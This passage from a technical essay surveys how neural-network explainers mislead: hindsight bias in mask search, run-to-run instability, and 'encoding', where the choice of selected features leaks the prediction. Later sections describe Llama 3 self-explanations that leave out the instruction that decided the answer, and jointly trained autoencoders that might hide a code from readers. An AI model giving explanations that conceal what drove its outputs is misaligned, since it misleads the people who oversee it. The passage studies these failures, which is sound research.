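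The hand-made constraints do not reduce hindsight bias. A penalty on ragged masks can remove swirls from a cup, but it does not make the search keep five digits when one is enough.

### Different answers from different runs

Kosan and colleagues measured how much an explanation depends on the random starting point. They ran each explainer three times on the same model and compared the ten highest-ranked edges, dividing the number of edges that two explanations shared by the number that appeared in either. For GNNExplainer, this overlap ranged from 0.18 (about three of ten edges shared) on a dataset of film collaborations to 0.80 on a dataset of molecules. Some of this difference is due to graph size. The film graphs average about 97 edges and the molecules about 16, so even random choices would overlap more on the molecules.

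GNNExplainer was less stable than PGExplainer, a trained explainer, on five of the six datasets. But CF², another per-instance method, was about as stable as PGExplainer on some datasets and more stable on others, so per-instance methods aren't always unstable. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) measures instability as the distance between the top six edges from different runs. On an artificial dataset, this distance averaged 4.39 for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer. Adding a term that aligns the model's internal representations reduced GNNExplainer's average to 2.21. The follow-up, *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023), reports a smaller gap on a set of molecules, with 4.78 for GNNExplainer and 3.42 for PGExplainer.

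Trained explainers also vary between runs. Across five training runs on the question-answering model, agreement between GraphMask's choices was 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Kosan and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's explanations changed from run to run but their quality hardly did. They conclude that several equally good explanations exist and that no single one is complete. Redundancy can thus cause both instability and hindsight bias, but the two problems need different remedies. In the digit example, a search could return any of the three 8s. Averaging many runs would reveal all three and raise recall from 20% to 60%, but it would never reveal the 1s, because no optimal mask contains them.

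### Is the smallest sufficient subset wrong?

A single 8 could be defended as the correct answer to a different question, which is what part of the input would have been enough alone. Kosan and colleagues define one standard type of explanation as the smallest subgraph that gives the same prediction, and erasure search makes no mistake by that definition. GNNExplainer is one of the two methods they recommend, partly because optimizing on the input itself gives it an inherent advantage at preserving the prediction.

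I think this defence works only if readers understand how little such an explanation promises.

The 8 is enough for a yes only while the other digits are absent. If the other five places held 1s, the answer would be no. A stricter test is to find the smallest set of digits that guarantees a yes whatever the others are. Here that set is the three 8s and the 3, because it leaves room for at most two 1s. It includes the 3, which the network ignores, and omits both 1s, which the network counted. So this stricter kind of sufficiency doesn't identify what the network used either.

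The difference matters when checking whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. If either an applicant's degree or their gender is enough for a hiring model to accept them, the smallest sufficient explanation can name the degree and leave out the gender, so it isn't evidence that the model ignored gender.

Optimizing on a single input also affects how researchers compare explanation methods. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) repeat a warning that a search can directly optimize scores based on removing features, so the resulting explanation can score well without reflecting how the model behaves.

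### Is working on one input to blame?

Integrated gradients also explains one input at a time, yet it scored 90.8 on the coloured edges. The method starts from a blank input b, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and averages the gradient of the output along the way. The credit for feature i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line).

If the network's score is the number of 8s minus the number of 1s, each 8 in the digit example gets +1, each 1 gets −1, and the 3 gets 0. The five 8s and 1s all get nonzero credit because the method doesn't penalize keeping them.

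This shows that working on one input doesn't in itself cause hindsight bias. A penalty for each part kept doesn't necessarily cause it either, since the amortized GraphMask minimized such a penalty and scored 99.4. The bias comes from combining the penalty with the freedom to choose a separate mask for each input after seeing which masks preserve the output.

But integrated gradients isn't a dependable replacement. The credit it assigned varied so much with the number of edges that no single cutoff separated used from unused edges in every graph. Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose the cutoff on examples with known answers, which nobody has for a real model. On De Cao and colleagues' counting task, integrated gradients diverged from the ideal by 0.27, the same as exact erasure. That test is stricter than F1 in one respect, because it requires equal credit for every counted digit, while F1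 only checks which edges pass the cutoff.

On the question-answering model, integrated gradients gave the bottom layer 11.3% of the credit and the top layer 55.7%. Schlichtkrull and colleagues trace this to the half-open edges along the line from b to x. Information from the bottom layer has to pass through half-open edges higher up, which systematically reduces that layer's credit.

More recent results are also mixed. Cai and colleagues measured how much more accurate a classifier was when they kept a method's top-ranked pixels than when they removed them, after retraining only its final layer. Integrated gradients was the best of three methods on three small image datasets. On a larger dataset, it scored 21.5 with one standard architecture but only 3.3 with another, SwinT, where its rankings were barely better than random.

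One cause they suggest is that effects can cancel along the line. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², the output stays at zero along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so neither feature gets credit, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise to the points along the line breaks up such cancellations. With that change, the score on SwinT rose to 30.1, and the method still worked on one image at a time.

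## Whether shared training or restricted information prevents misleading masks

On the coloured edges, GraphMask's trained version avoided the hindsight bias of its per-instance version. Schlichtkrull and colleagues attribute this to training on many graphs and to deciding whether to keep each edge using only information available when the model computed the message along that edge. An explainer without this restriction has look-ahead, meaning access to later layers or the final output of the model it explains.

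The per-instance version lacks more than those two features. In the trained version, one function computes every gate:

gate = g(state of the sending node, state of the receiving node, message).

In the per-instance version, Schlichtkrull and colleagues optimized each gate directly as a free number because they considered it wasteful to train g on a single graph. Free numbers can differ between two edges that carry the same message between nodes in the same states, while g must give both edges the same gate. GraphMask may therefore succeed because of shared training, restricted information, or the requirement that identical edges get the same gate.

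### What each feature does on the coloured edges

Identical treatment only matters if the edges are in fact identical, and in this test they are. Every node starts from the same vector, which encodes the two colours in the question and nothing else. The message along an edge is

ReLU(W × starting vector + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W and b depend only on the edge's colour. Two red edges in the same graph therefore carry the same message and get the same gate. GraphMask does draw its gates at random during training, but both edges have the same chance of staying open. So g can't deliberately keep one red edge and drop the others, whatever graphs it was trained on.

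This rules out the single-edge mask, but an explainer can still drop one of the two colours being compared. Suppose the task is to decide whether red edges outnumber blue ones in a graph with three red edges, two blue and one green, and assume for simplicity that dropped edges contribute nothing. If g has access to the answer, it can keep the three red edges and drop the blue ones, since red still outnumbers blue. When the answer is no, it can drop everything. Recall is 60% in the first case and zero in the second.

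Without look-ahead, g receives only the question and the colour of the edge, which don't reveal the answer. Suppose the training set contains one yes graph and one no graph for this question, each with at least one red edge. Keeping only red edges gives yes for both graphs, and keeping only blue edges, or none, gives no for both. So g must keep both red and blue edges to get both answers right. In principle, two well-chosen graphs per question would be enough to prevent these misleading masks.

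If the training set is a single graph, however, restricting the information no longer helps. Training can produce parameters that implement "keep red, drop blue" because that rule works for the only graph. Those parameters encode the answer even though g never receives it as an input. Withholding the answer works only if the training set contains inputs that have different answers and that the explainer can't tell apart.

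| Explainer | Edges kept when the answer is yes | Edges kept when the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| A free number for each edge | One red | None |
| One function, trained on one graph | All red | None |
| One function, trained on many graphs, with look-ahead | All red | None |
| One function, trained on many graphs, without look-ahead | All red and blue | All red and blue |

These are the lowest-loss masks according to the argument above. Schlichtkrull and colleagues' experiment covers only the first and last rows, and its results fit both. If the argument is right, neither shared training nor restricted information would have prevented misleading masks here without the other.

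Identical treatment doesn't require a trained explainer, since a per-instance search could use one number for all identical edges. Its effect also depends on the penalty. If the penalty is the sum of the weights, giving each of three red edges a weight of one third produces the same penalty and the same total message as keeping one edge. GraphMask avoids this because its penalty counts every gate that isn't exactly zero.

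Identical parts are rare in real models. A language model encodes each word's position and context, so two occurrences of "awful" have different internal states, and a flexible enough explainer could keep one and drop the other. The test with coloured edges may therefore overstate how much a shared function helps elsewhere.

### Noise in place of masks

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, built a per-instance and a trained version of the same explainer for image classifiers. Their method, an information bottleneck, partly replaces the activations R of one layer with noise ε:

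Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε.

The noise has the same mean and variance as the activations normally have. The mask λ takes values between 0, where only noise gets through, and 1, where the activation passes unchanged. The method minimizes

(classification loss) + β × (information that gets through),

where the second term is an upper bound on how much Z reveals about R. If no information from a region gets through, the classifier can do without that region. But Schulz and colleagues point out that the classifier may still use it when there is no noise, which is exactly the gap that hindsight bias exploits. After optimization, the classifier usually gives the target class a probability close to 1. They take this as a sign that the method removed only evidence against that class. GNNExplainer's objective also favours removing such evidence.

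The per-sample bottleneck optimizes the mask λ separately for each image. It starts by letting almost everything through and takes 10 optimization steps, each on 10 copies of the image with different noise. The readout bottleneck instead trains a small network on the whole ImageNet training set to predict λ. The classifier first runs without noise, and the readout network uses its activations from several depths to predict λ for a second run with noise. Some of these activations come from layers above the one that receives the noise, so the prediction can use features that the classifier computes after that layer.

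The per-sample search's loss depends on the classifier's output for that image, so both versions use information about the outcome. The comparison therefore comes close to testing shared training alone.

Schulz and colleagues ran several tests, including a degradation test and a location test. In the degradation test, they replaced image tiles with a constant, once starting from the highest-ranked tile and once from the lowest-ranked, and measured the area between the two curves of the classifier's score. In the location test, they measured the share of top-ranked pixels that fell inside a box around the object. A higher result is better in both tests. The two versions used the same β.

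| Test | Per-sample | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation, ResNet-50, 8 × 8 tiles | 0.572 | 0.536 |
| Degradation, ResNet-50, 14 × 14 tiles | 0.571 | 0.536 |
| Degradation, VGG-16, 8 × 8 tiles | 0.582 | 0.490 |
| Degradation, VGG-16, 14 × 14 tiles | 0.585 | 0.536 |
| Location, ResNet-50 | 0.620 | 0.484 |
| Location, VGG-16 | 0.593 | 0.437 |

The per-sample version did better in all six of these comparisons, and Schulz and colleagues generally recommend it. It had a small advantage because they trained the readout network only at the β that had worked best for the per-sample version. Even so, these results provide no evidence that shared training improves explanations when the explainer has look-ahead.

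These tests don't settle whether it reduces hindsight bias. The location test rewards plausible explanations, but as Schulz and colleagues note, a classifier might recognize a locomotive by the tracks. The degradation test can partly detect hindsight bias. If a picture shows two monkeys and the mask keeps only one, removing the top-ranked tiles leaves the other monkey visible, so the classifier's score falls slowly. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the per-sample version may discard evidence when an image contains several instances of the object, but averaging the scores over all images can hide such cases.

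### The objection to look-ahead

De Cao et al. and Schlichtkrull et al. both object that the readout network uses later layers (look-ahead) and is therefore prone to hindsight bias. The objection is reasonable, given what an explainer with access to the answer could do on the coloured edges, but neither group tested a readout network with look-ahead. De Cao et al. compared DiffMask with the per-sample version. Schlichtkrull et al. adapted the readout version to graphs but first removed its look-ahead, because they expected it to cause hindsight bias.

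The adapted version of the information bottleneck learned from many graphs, had no look-ahead and computed its gates from the same inputs as GraphMask, so it also treated identical edges alike. But its F1 was about half of GraphMask's, and in Schlichtkrull and colleagues' example it gave some credit to every edge, including edges of irrelevant colours. These three features together therefore don't guarantee a good explanation. The different gates and penalty probably caused the poor result, since GraphMask's gates can close completely, while the bottleneck's only add more or less noise.

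DiffMask provides more direct evidence about look-ahead. It uses the model's internal states up to a chosen layer to select which input words to mask, and De Cao and colleagues varied that layer. On the counting task, an explainer with access only to the digits' embeddings (the vectors that represent them at the input) gave equal credit to every digit, because those vectors don't indicate which digits matter. With access to the next layer, which combines each digit with the question, the explainer kept only the digits named in the question. Some access to later computation can therefore make an explanation more precise.

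In a 24-layer question-answering model, DiffMask masked more of the input as it gained access to higher layers, eventually masking over 95% of the words. The model still made the same prediction more than 90% of the time. In the passage about the Broncos, DiffMask masked "Santa Clara Marriott", a wrong candidate answer, only once it had access to between 13 and 16 layers.

De Cao and colleagues interpret this as the depth at which the model has established that the hotel is irrelevant. But the states at that depth may already contain the answer. If so, the explainer could be dropping whatever the answer makes unnecessary. Part of the trend also comes from DiffMask's design. It drops a word if the classifier for any layer up to the chosen one marks it for removal, so including more layers can never bring a word back.

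Two findings suggest that these explainers didn't simply use the model's answer to decide what to keep. When the question-answering model was wrong, DiffMask still kept the words of the correct answer about 60% of the time, although the model's wrong answer could probably be reproduced without them. Similarly, the edges GraphMask kept on its own question-answering model connected the query to the predicted entity in 72.1% of cases and to the average candidate in 69.2%. An explainer that used the answer to discard everything unnecessary should have favoured the predicted entity much more.

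Neither finding separates the effect of restricted information from that of shared training. The restriction is also weaker near the top of a model, where an explainer may use everything computed so far, which can include most of the answer.

### PGExplainer and the claim of a global view

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, introduced PGExplainer, which combines shared training with extensive look-ahead. Its objective closely follows GNNExplainer's, but a small network computes the edge weights instead of a separate search. To explain the label of node v, it calculates the score of the edge between nodes i and j as

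MLP(zᵢ, zⱼ, zᵥ),

where MLP is the small network and each z is a node's representation after the last graph layer. In their experiments, the model computes the label from zᵥ with just one more layer, so PGExplainer has almost direct access to the answer.

Luo and colleagues tested PGExplainer on artificial graphs with planted patterns, such as houses and rings, and on molecules that cause mutations. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random pattern edge above a random other edge. PGExplainer beat GNNExplainer on all six datasets, by up to 13.0% when explaining node labels and 24.7% when explaining labels of whole graphs. It was also up to 108 times faster, not counting its training. One molecule had two nitro groups (NO₂), which are known to cause mutations. PGExplainer marked both, while GNNExplainer marked only part of one, along with carbon rings, which occur in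 both classes of molecule.

Luo and colleagues attribute the advantage to PGExplainer's "global view" of the model. This is plausible for the carbon rings, since comparing many molecules can reveal that the rings don't distinguish the classes. However, the test counts the planted pattern or the known chemical group as the correct answer, whatever the model used. It is also a weak test for hindsight bias, as are GNNExplainer's own tests with planted patterns. PGExplainer performed well on all but one artificial dataset even without penalties on size or intermediate weights, and without a size penalty, an explainer gains little by discarding redundant evidence.

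Luo and colleagues also varied the amount of sharing directly, by training PGExplainer on between 1 and 30 examples and evaluating it on others. With more training examples, its AUC rose and varied less between runs, while its look-ahead stayed the same. So learning from more examples helps a trained explainer on new ones. But the explainer trained on one example had to explain different examples, which a per-instance search never has to do. A fairer test would have scored it on the example it was trained on.

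The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) praised the results but asked Luo and colleagues to make sure others could reproduce them and to avoid the phrase "global explanations". Two groups have since written reproduction reports. According to the *PGExplainer* code page, which lists both, the first used different graph networks from the original. Any disagreement between that report and the original is therefore hard to interpret, because explanations of different networks can differ for good reasons.

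Later benchmarks don't show a general advantage for trained explainers. Kosan and colleagues tested seven methods for finding sufficient subgraphs, including PGExplainer and GNNExplainer, and found that none was best on every dataset. They recommend GNNExplainer, which searches on each graph, and RCExplainer, which uses a trained network. RCExplainer did very well on one set of molecules but poorly on datasets of film collaborations and sentences. PGExplainer's results also vary widely, with fidelity (higher is better) ranging from −4.4% to 25.0% across datasets and two types of graph network in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026).

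PGExplainer has the better record on stability. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) cites an earlier evaluation in which PGExplainer's explanations were 35% less unstable than the average for other explainers. This agrees with most of Kosan and colleagues' comparisons between runs. But stable explanations can all be wrong in the same way, as when an explainer with look-ahead always drops the rival colour.

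*Towards Comprehensive and Prerequisite-Free Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) treats per-instance methods such as GNNExplainer as an ideal reference for trained explainers, because they fit each graph separately and so don't get worse when new graphs differ from the training graphs. These methods are a sensible reference for fidelity, but hindsight bias would make them a poor one on the coloured edges.

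GNNExplainer also doesn't represent all per-instance methods. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) compares it with SubgraphX, which searches through subgraphs of each input. When both selected the same number of edges, removing GNNExplainer's selection changed the prediction more often than removing SubgraphX's in seven of nine combinations of dataset and model, with no clear difference in the other two. The paper describes this comparison as exploratory and does not rank the methods overall. Comparing PGExplainer with GNNExplainer therefore tests two particular designs, which differ in more than whether training is shared.

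### The experiment that would separate the causes

The coloured-edge task could settle most of this, because the correct explanation is known. The experiment would use GraphMask's gate function, penalty and learned replacements throughout, with the replacements always learned from the whole dataset so that no single graph could shape them. It would then vary two things:

- **Training:** fit the gate function separately to each graph it explains, or once to many graphs.
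- **Look-ahead:** give the gate function only what GraphMask normally receives, or add the central node's final state, from which the model computes its answer.

If shared training is enough, the function trained on many graphs should keep both colours even when look-ahead gives it the final state. If restricted information is also necessary, that function should drop the rival colour once it has the final state. The functions fitted to single graphs should drop the rival colour either way if, as argued, their parameters store the answer.

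To test the effect of identical treatment, one could attach a small random label to each outer node and pass it to the gate function, which could then distinguish edges of the same colour. If the version with shared training and look-ahead then started keeping a single red edge, identical treatment had been preventing it. A second test would add identical treatment to a per-instance search by using one number for all edges of the same colour.

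No one appears to have run this full comparison. Schlichtkrull and colleagues changed all three features at once, and Schulz and colleagues compared separate and shared training but gave both access to information about the outcome. DiffMask's counting task would allow a quick partial test, because the final state of its recurrent layer contains the answer. De Cao and colleagues show explainers with access to the two layers before the recurrent layer. The test would also give an explainer that final state and check whether the 1s disappear from the explanation.

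## Explainers that reveal the prediction through what they select

GraphMask and DiffMask test their masks on the frozen model they explain. Two earlier methods, L2X (2018) and INVASE (2019), instead train a new network, the predictor, to test their selections. The explainer network, called the selector, chooses features of the input, and the predictor predicts the class from those features alone. Both networks are trained together, based on how well the predictor does.

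Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X as a way to find the k features that carry the most information about a model's output. Measuring that information requires the probability of each class given only the selected values. Nobody can compute this for a large network, so the predictor learns an approximation. One training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of inputs and record the class probabilities that the model under study gives for each.
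2. The selector scores every feature, and random sampling turns the scores into a mask that keeps about k of them. The mask values are close to 0 or 1 but can still vary smoothly.
3. Multiply each input by its mask, setting the other features to zero.
4. The predictor computes class probabilities from the masked input.
5. Adjust both networks to bring the predictor's probabilities closer to the model's.

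After training, the explanation of a new input is the k features with the highest scores.

INVASE, by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, does not fix the number of selected features, k. Its selector gives each feature its own probability of being kept, and the objective adds a penalty of λ for every feature kept. Learning from randomly sampled selections is noisy, so a third network, which receives the whole input, provides a baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score reduces the noise without changing which selections are best.

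*Explaining by Removing* notes that L2X measures information only if the predictor gives the true class probabilities for the selected values. Joint training can break this condition because the predictor trains only on subsets that the selector chose. It therefore learns the probability of each class given both the values and the fact that the selector chose them, and that choice can reveal more about the class than the values do.

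### One blank pixel

Suppose a classifier separates two equally common classes of image, and the corner pixels are blank in every image. The selector could show the top-left pixel for one class and the bottom-right pixel for the other. A predictor trained alongside it can learn this rule and score 100%, although a blank pixel contains no information about the image. This is called encoding: the choice of features reveals information about the prediction beyond what their values provide.

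A different predictor, trained on random subsets of pixels, scores 50% on the selector's explanations, the same as guessing. In its training data, each corner is always blank and is visible equally often in both classes, so a visible corner is no evidence for either class.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found that L2X can reveal the prediction through the features it selects. When L2X selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, its predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. They also proved that a jointly trained method with a penalty for each selected feature, such as INVASE, selects at most one feature at its optimum if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes. In a 784-pixel image, the position of one pixel can distinguish 784 classes. Two pixels can form 306,936 pairs,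 enough to encode finely graded probabilities as well.

Text models have the same problem. Some classifiers first extract a few words from the text, called a rationale, and then classify the rationale alone. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives the example of an extractor that outputs a full stop for every positive text and a comma for every negative one, so the classifier labels every text correctly from a rationale that is useless as an explanation.

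Encoding can also be harder to spot. For a patient with chest pain, the best guide to the risk of death may be a heart scan if troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, and a chest X-ray if it is normal. A selector can use troponin to decide which image to show and then leave troponin out, because the predictor can infer from the choice of image whether troponin was abnormal. Jethani and colleagues call such an input a control flow feature and proved that when the selector and predictor are trained together, the best solution omits it.

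Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets in which one feature determines which of the others matter. L2X selected that feature for 24% to 62% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and INVASE for 38% to 47%, whereas the proof implies 0%. They attribute the difference to incomplete training in INVASE and to a k in L2X that was large enough to include extra features.

### Training the predictor on random subsets

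Their remedy is EVAL-X, the second predictor from the corner example. It learns to predict the label from random subsets of the features, keeping each feature with probability one half. The masks it trains on don't depend on the input, so it can't learn any code, and a perfectly trained EVAL-X would give the true class probabilities for any subset. To test an explainer, one gives its selections to EVAL-X and checks how far the accuracy falls.

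REAL-X uses the same idea during training. Its predictor learns only from random subsets, so it does not adapt to the subsets the selector chooses. The selector learns to choose small subsets from which the predictor performs well.

Jethani and colleagues compared these methods on the digits, together with BASE-X, a jointly trained control that uses REAL-X's optimizer and penalty.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor (%) | Accuracy with EVAL-X (%) |
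|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |

Guessing among ten digits gives about 10% accuracy, so L2X's pixel was nearly useless to a predictor that hadn't learned the code. In detecting an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, the three jointly trained methods fell to between 51.7% and 54.0% accuracy with EVAL-X, where guessing gives about 50%. REAL-X did better. Two radiologists also ranked the methods' selections for 50 of the X-rays by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank at 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. However, the radiologists could judge only how plausible the selections were.

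The comparison also puts L2X at a disadvantage. For each method, Jethani and colleagues used the fewest features that brought the accuracy of the method's own predictor within 5% of that of a model that used the whole image. A method that can encode the prediction in its selection meets this standard with one pixel. L2X can do much better with more features. When Chen and colleagues had it select ten words from each film review, the original classifier gave the same output on those words alone as on the full review in 90.8% of cases. That classifier had never trained with the selector, so it can't have learned a code.

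Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, reached a similar conclusion about attention, the weights by which many networks scale the parts of their input. People often take a large weight as a sign of importance. Bai and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier whose attention could reach only the first five words of a film review and four extra tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D". They added the same four tokens to every review, so the tokens can't be evidence of its sentiment. Yet in the simpler of two designs, positive reviews had 68.0% of their attention on "A", and negative reviews had 93.4% on the other three, so the weights themselves carried information about sentiment to the layers above.

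One of their remedies resembles REAL-X. They trained the later layers with random attention, froze them, and only then trained the attention. The share of attention on the extra tokens fell to 6.9% for positive reviews and 20.6% for negative ones. The other remedy keeps joint training but gives less weight to examples whose label is easy to guess from the mask alone. It reduced both shares to under 7%.

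Bai and colleagues also gave L2X's selector the model's prediction as an extra input, an extreme form of look-ahead that should make encoding very easy. On film reviews, the share of selections that preserved the original model's output fell from 89.2% to 48.8%, and the selector often chose words such as "and". With random pretraining, the share rose to 97.1%. But on images of the digits 3 and 8, random pretraining reached only 66.3%, while reweighting reached 99.8%. They suggest that digits are hard to recognize from random pixels, so the pretrained layers learned too little.

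### A formal definition and the scores that satisfy it

A large drop in accuracy suggests encoding but doesn't define it. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supplied a definition. Let e(x) be the set of features that an explainer selects for input x, let v be one such set, and let a be the values of those features. The explainer encodes if, for some share of inputs greater than zero,

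p(y | features v have values a, and e(x) = v) ≠ p(y | features v have values a).

If the two sides are equal, a reader learns nothing from the choice beyond the values shown. In the corner example they differ, since the left side is 1 for the correct class and the right side is 0.5.

The definition also covers cases in which the selected word looks like good evidence. Given the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," an explainer can use "not great" to determine that the review is negative and then select "terrible", which is a stronger sign of a negative review but describes the day. EVAL-X would rate this choice highly because reviews that contain "terrible" are usually negative.

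Puli and colleagues distinguish two standards for a score. A weak detector never gives its best possible score to an explainer that encodes. A strong detector ranks every explainer that encodes below every one that doesn't. In their example with three fair coins, 90% of the time the label copies coin a if coin c shows heads and coin b if c shows tails. An explainer that shows only a when c is heads and only b when c is tails encodes, because someone who knows just the value of a can predict the label with 70% accuracy, while someone who also knows that the explainer selected a can infer that c was heads and reach 90%.

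ROAR and FRESH, two established tests, give this explainer a perfect score. In Puli and colleagues' account, they measure how little the remaining features reveal about the label, and once the deciding coin is gone, the other two reveal nothing. EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. STRIPE-X, which Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty:

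STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × (information about the label in the choice, given the values shown).

The scores for the coins follow from these definitions, with α at 20, the value that Puli and colleagues used in their experiments.

| Coins shown | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and the coin it picks out | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the coin that c picks out | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
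| Always c alone | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

EVAL-X scores the complete explanation highest, as a weak detector should, but it scores the encoding explanation above the one that shows c alone. REAL-X trains its selector on essentially the same score, so when a size limit rules out the complete explanation and leaves room for only one coin, it should learn to encode. Puli and colleagues found that when REAL-X could select only one feature, it left out the control flow feature on at least 80% of artificial inputs. It also did so on every image in a test where a coloured patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. In the 2021 experiments, which had no such limit, REAL-X selected the control flow feature every time. Training on random subsets therefore prevents codes made of blank pixels, but it prevents the kind in the troponin example only if the explanation is large enough to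 include troponin.

STRIPE-X is a strong detector if α is large enough. Explainers that don't encode always score at least as well as guessing, which scores −0.69 for two equally likely labels, so a score below that is evidence of encoding. But trained networks estimate both of STRIPE-X's terms, and a large α magnifies their errors.

### Choosing features without access to the others

A more radical approach is to make encoding impossible. In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) proved that a selection reveals nothing extra about the label or the hidden features if and only if its probability depends solely on the values of the features it shows. They built a test with ten binary features and computed the best accuracy any such selector can reach with a given number of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and another method, TabNet, all exceeded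 this limit, so all four revealed extra information.

Their own method, SUWR, starts with every feature hidden. At each step it either stops or reveals more features, using only the values it has already revealed, and it can't hide a feature again. A feature that stays hidden therefore never influences the selection. For the coins, SUWR would have to reveal c first and then a or b. It has to make the first choice before seeing any values, so the probabilities for that choice are the same for every input.

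SUWR always selected the control flow feature in an artificial benchmark like the one from 2021, and it predicted unseen data better than the four other methods did. Its selector and predictor train together, so joint training is safe if the selector can't access hidden features. But the guarantee covers only the features behind SUWR's own predictions and doesn't extend to a separate model that SUWR might imitate.

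### Can a search on one input encode?

A code like the corner pixels needs a convention that holds across inputs, which the two networks can learn by training jointly on a dataset. If they trained on a single image, the predictor could output the right class for any mask, and the lowest-penalty mask would be empty. De Cao and colleagues saw something like this when they fitted DiffMask's replacements to one sentence and the search masked everything. A search that tests masks on a frozen model can't establish a convention either, because the model doesn't adapt to the masks.

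Per-instance explanations therefore avoid arbitrary codes, but they can still encode the prediction. Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding applies to any rule that turns inputs into selections, whether a network learned the rule or a search computes each selection. For example, erasure search on the digit-counting task keeps one 8 when the answer is yes and nothing when it is no. An empty mask shows no values, but anyone who knows how the search works can tell that the answer is no. Empty masks consistently mean no because the search applies the same objective to every input.

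Even when the reader already has the answer that the mask reveals, the explanation is harmful because it leaves out the 1s, which helped determine whether the search kept an 8 or nothing. In this case, encoding and hindsight bias both describe that omission.

But the definition also covers the explanation that De Cao and colleagues treat as correct. For the digits 8 1 8 3 8 1, that explanation shows all the 8s and 1s and hides the 3. If every digit is equally likely, the hidden one could be a 1, which would make the answer no, so the visible digits alone make a yes 90% likely. A reader who also knows that the explainer shows every 8 and every 1 can be certain of a yes. For the single 8 that the search selects, the figures are 72% and 100%. Dropping a part because it is irrelevant always reveals something about that part, so I think it is more useful to ask how much an explanation encodes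 than whether it does.

The problem is more serious when the explainer receives the label. Suppose a hospital note contains one worrying phrase and one reassuring phrase, and the whole note leaves the chance of readmission at 50%. An explainer shows the worrying phrase if it has to justify "readmitted" and the reassuring phrase if it has to justify "not readmitted". If the label it receives is the true outcome, its choice reveals that outcome every time, even though the full note predicts it no better than chance. This leak can occur without any training or a second network.

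Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, showed that widely used per-instance methods can have this problem. SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM each explain a class that the user supplies. When that class is the true label, the top-ranked features can predict it better than all the features together. This happened with many of the seven methods they tested on heart recordings, photographs of retinas and hospital discharge notes. Errors in the evaluating network could account for part of the excess. But two alternative methods that can't leak the label exceeded the full-input score by much less on average, so leakage is more likely to be the main cause.

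Supplying the model's predicted class instead of the true one removes the average advantage, because the prediction contains no information that isn't in the input. Individual explanations can still make the prediction look too certain by leaving out evidence against it. The alternative methods try to avoid this by preserving the probabilities of all classes. They did better on average for the recordings and the retinas, but not for the discharge notes.

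### Explanations that language models write

A language model that explains its own answer also selects evidence after processing the whole input. In 2024, Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 artificial reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." Each ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment towards the film and for all the words it had based its selection on. For this review, Llama 3 selected only "hollow" when the ending was "that is it" and only "resplendent" when the ending reversed the adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, it chose the adjective that applied to the film and left out the ending, which plays the same role as troponin. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the −0.69 expected from guessing. Puli and colleagues built the reviews to allow this pattern, so the 70% doesn't measure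 how common it is in ordinary text.

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) examined a related problem in written explanations by comparing the words that language models cite with the words that simple linear classifiers rely on in three text classification tasks. When a model's prediction was wrong, its explanation cited more words that count against the true label. This would happen if the models chose evidence to support whatever they had predicted, but also if those words had caused the mistakes, so the result does not test for encoding.

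Another approach is to measure how much an explanation helps a second model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), step-by-step rationales from a Llama model raised DeepSeek-R1's exact-match score by 17.9 points. Lists of important sentences raised it by 3.9, and lists of single words lowered it by 0.1. Such a test can reward an explanation for revealing the prediction, because a rationale that states the answer would greatly help the second model. Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding covers only selections of input features, and they left extending it to free text for future work.

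Natural-language autoencoders describe a model's hidden activations in words, and a description counts as faithful if the activations can be reconstructed from it. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), this test can miss individual false claims, because changing one claim may not affect the reconstruction. If the network that writes the descriptions is trained together with the one that reads them, the two could also learn a code, as L2X's selector and predictor did. The reconstructions would then be accurate even if the descriptions were wrong when read as ordinary English.

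## Networks trained to predict Shapley values

Explainers that output masks can leave out evidence or encode the prediction in the mask, because many different masks score well. Each input has only one correct set of Shapley values, so a network trained to predict them can fail only by being inaccurate. Amortization should therefore work at least as well for Shapley values as for other explanations.

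### Dividing the output among the features

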